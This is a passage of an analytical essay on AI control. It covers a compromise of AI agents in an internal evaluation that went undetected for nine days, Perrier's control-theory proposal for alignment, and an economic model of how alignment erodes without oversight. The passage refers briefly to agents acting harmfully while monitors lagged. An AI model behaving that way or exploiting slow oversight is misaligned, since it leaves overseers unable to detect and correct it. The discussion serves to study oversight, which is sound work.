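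Containment therefore began nine days after the compromise started and a week after it ended. With a monitor this slow, the delay calculation for Simplex systems would require limiting the agents' powers so that nine days of their worst behaviour remained recoverable. The agents were running in an internal evaluation without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so the nine-day delay doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI would detect misuse there. OpenAI acknowledges that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

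### The case for control theory, and the objection

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much alignment research reports how particular models behaved in particular tests, and Perrier objects that such results are hard to generalise or compare. Control theory requires researchers to specify the system's state, how it changes, and what the controller can measure and influence. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to social institutions, and proposes specifying these things for each layer so researchers can see whether a control at one layer undermines a control at another.

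The main criticism, as Perrier recognises, is that formal control of such systems is infeasible. The states of the middle layers, which cover training and internal representations, are high-dimensional and only partly observable. In response, Perrier proposes using stochastic control to estimate hidden states from noisy measurements and to keep the system safe with high probability rather than with certainty.

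A toy model in the paper shows what this answer still assumes. The model's weights w change with each training update, and a safety score is

y = c·w + noise,

where the vector c is known and the noise follows a normal distribution. An engineer can design a controller that keeps this score near its target. For a real language model, nobody has a known c that converts billions of weights into toxicity. If an estimate of c is wrong, the controller can hold the estimated score on target while the behaviour moves away from it. The model also treats the hazard as random noise and not as an attacker.

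The objection is strongest for agents with broad access, because no one can list the effects of their actions in advance. It is weaker for an agent with a capped payment tool or a fixed set of reversible operations, because designers can know the state and the largest possible drop in the safety margin. Control theory can also guide design without proving safety. For example, designers could have predicted the failure of the one-step driving guardrail from the difference between safe and recoverable states.

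### A rate comparison with assumed rates

An equation can have the form of a rate comparison without anyone having measured the rates. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model how well AI systems across an economy stay aligned with human intent. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and changes at

dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − ηΔτ.

T is the share of human time spent steering and checking the systems. Δ is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share whose results people can afford to verify, or zero if the difference is negative. The coefficient η sets how quickly an unverified system drifts. The first term is a restoration rate and the second is an erosion rate. For constant inputs, the two rates balance at τ = T/(T + ηΔ).

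Catalini and colleagues prove that τ never leaves the interval from 0 to 1. This is forward invariance, but it only ensures that τ remains a valid proportion, and the invariant set includes τ = 0, which is total misalignment.

A more useful question is whether people could keep alignment above some floor, such as 0.8. At that level, restoration is 0.2T and erosion is 0.8ηΔ, so T must be at least 4ηΔ. If the gap Δ is 0.4 and η is 1, T must be at least 1.6, which is more than all the human time in the model. If η is 0.25, T need only be 0.4. With that gap, whether oversight can keep alignment above 0.8 therefore depends on η, which nobody has measured.

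The form of the equation is also an assumption. Earlier in the paper, Catalini and colleagues use a version in which neither rate depends on τ, so alignment rises or falls steadily instead of settling at a balance. They also assume that using AI to verify AI multiplies η by a large factor, because the two systems share blind spots. That is plausible, but the size of the factor is unknown, and they plot their trajectories with values chosen for illustration. The model is useful for identifying quantities worth measuring, but it can't be used to establish which rate is larger.
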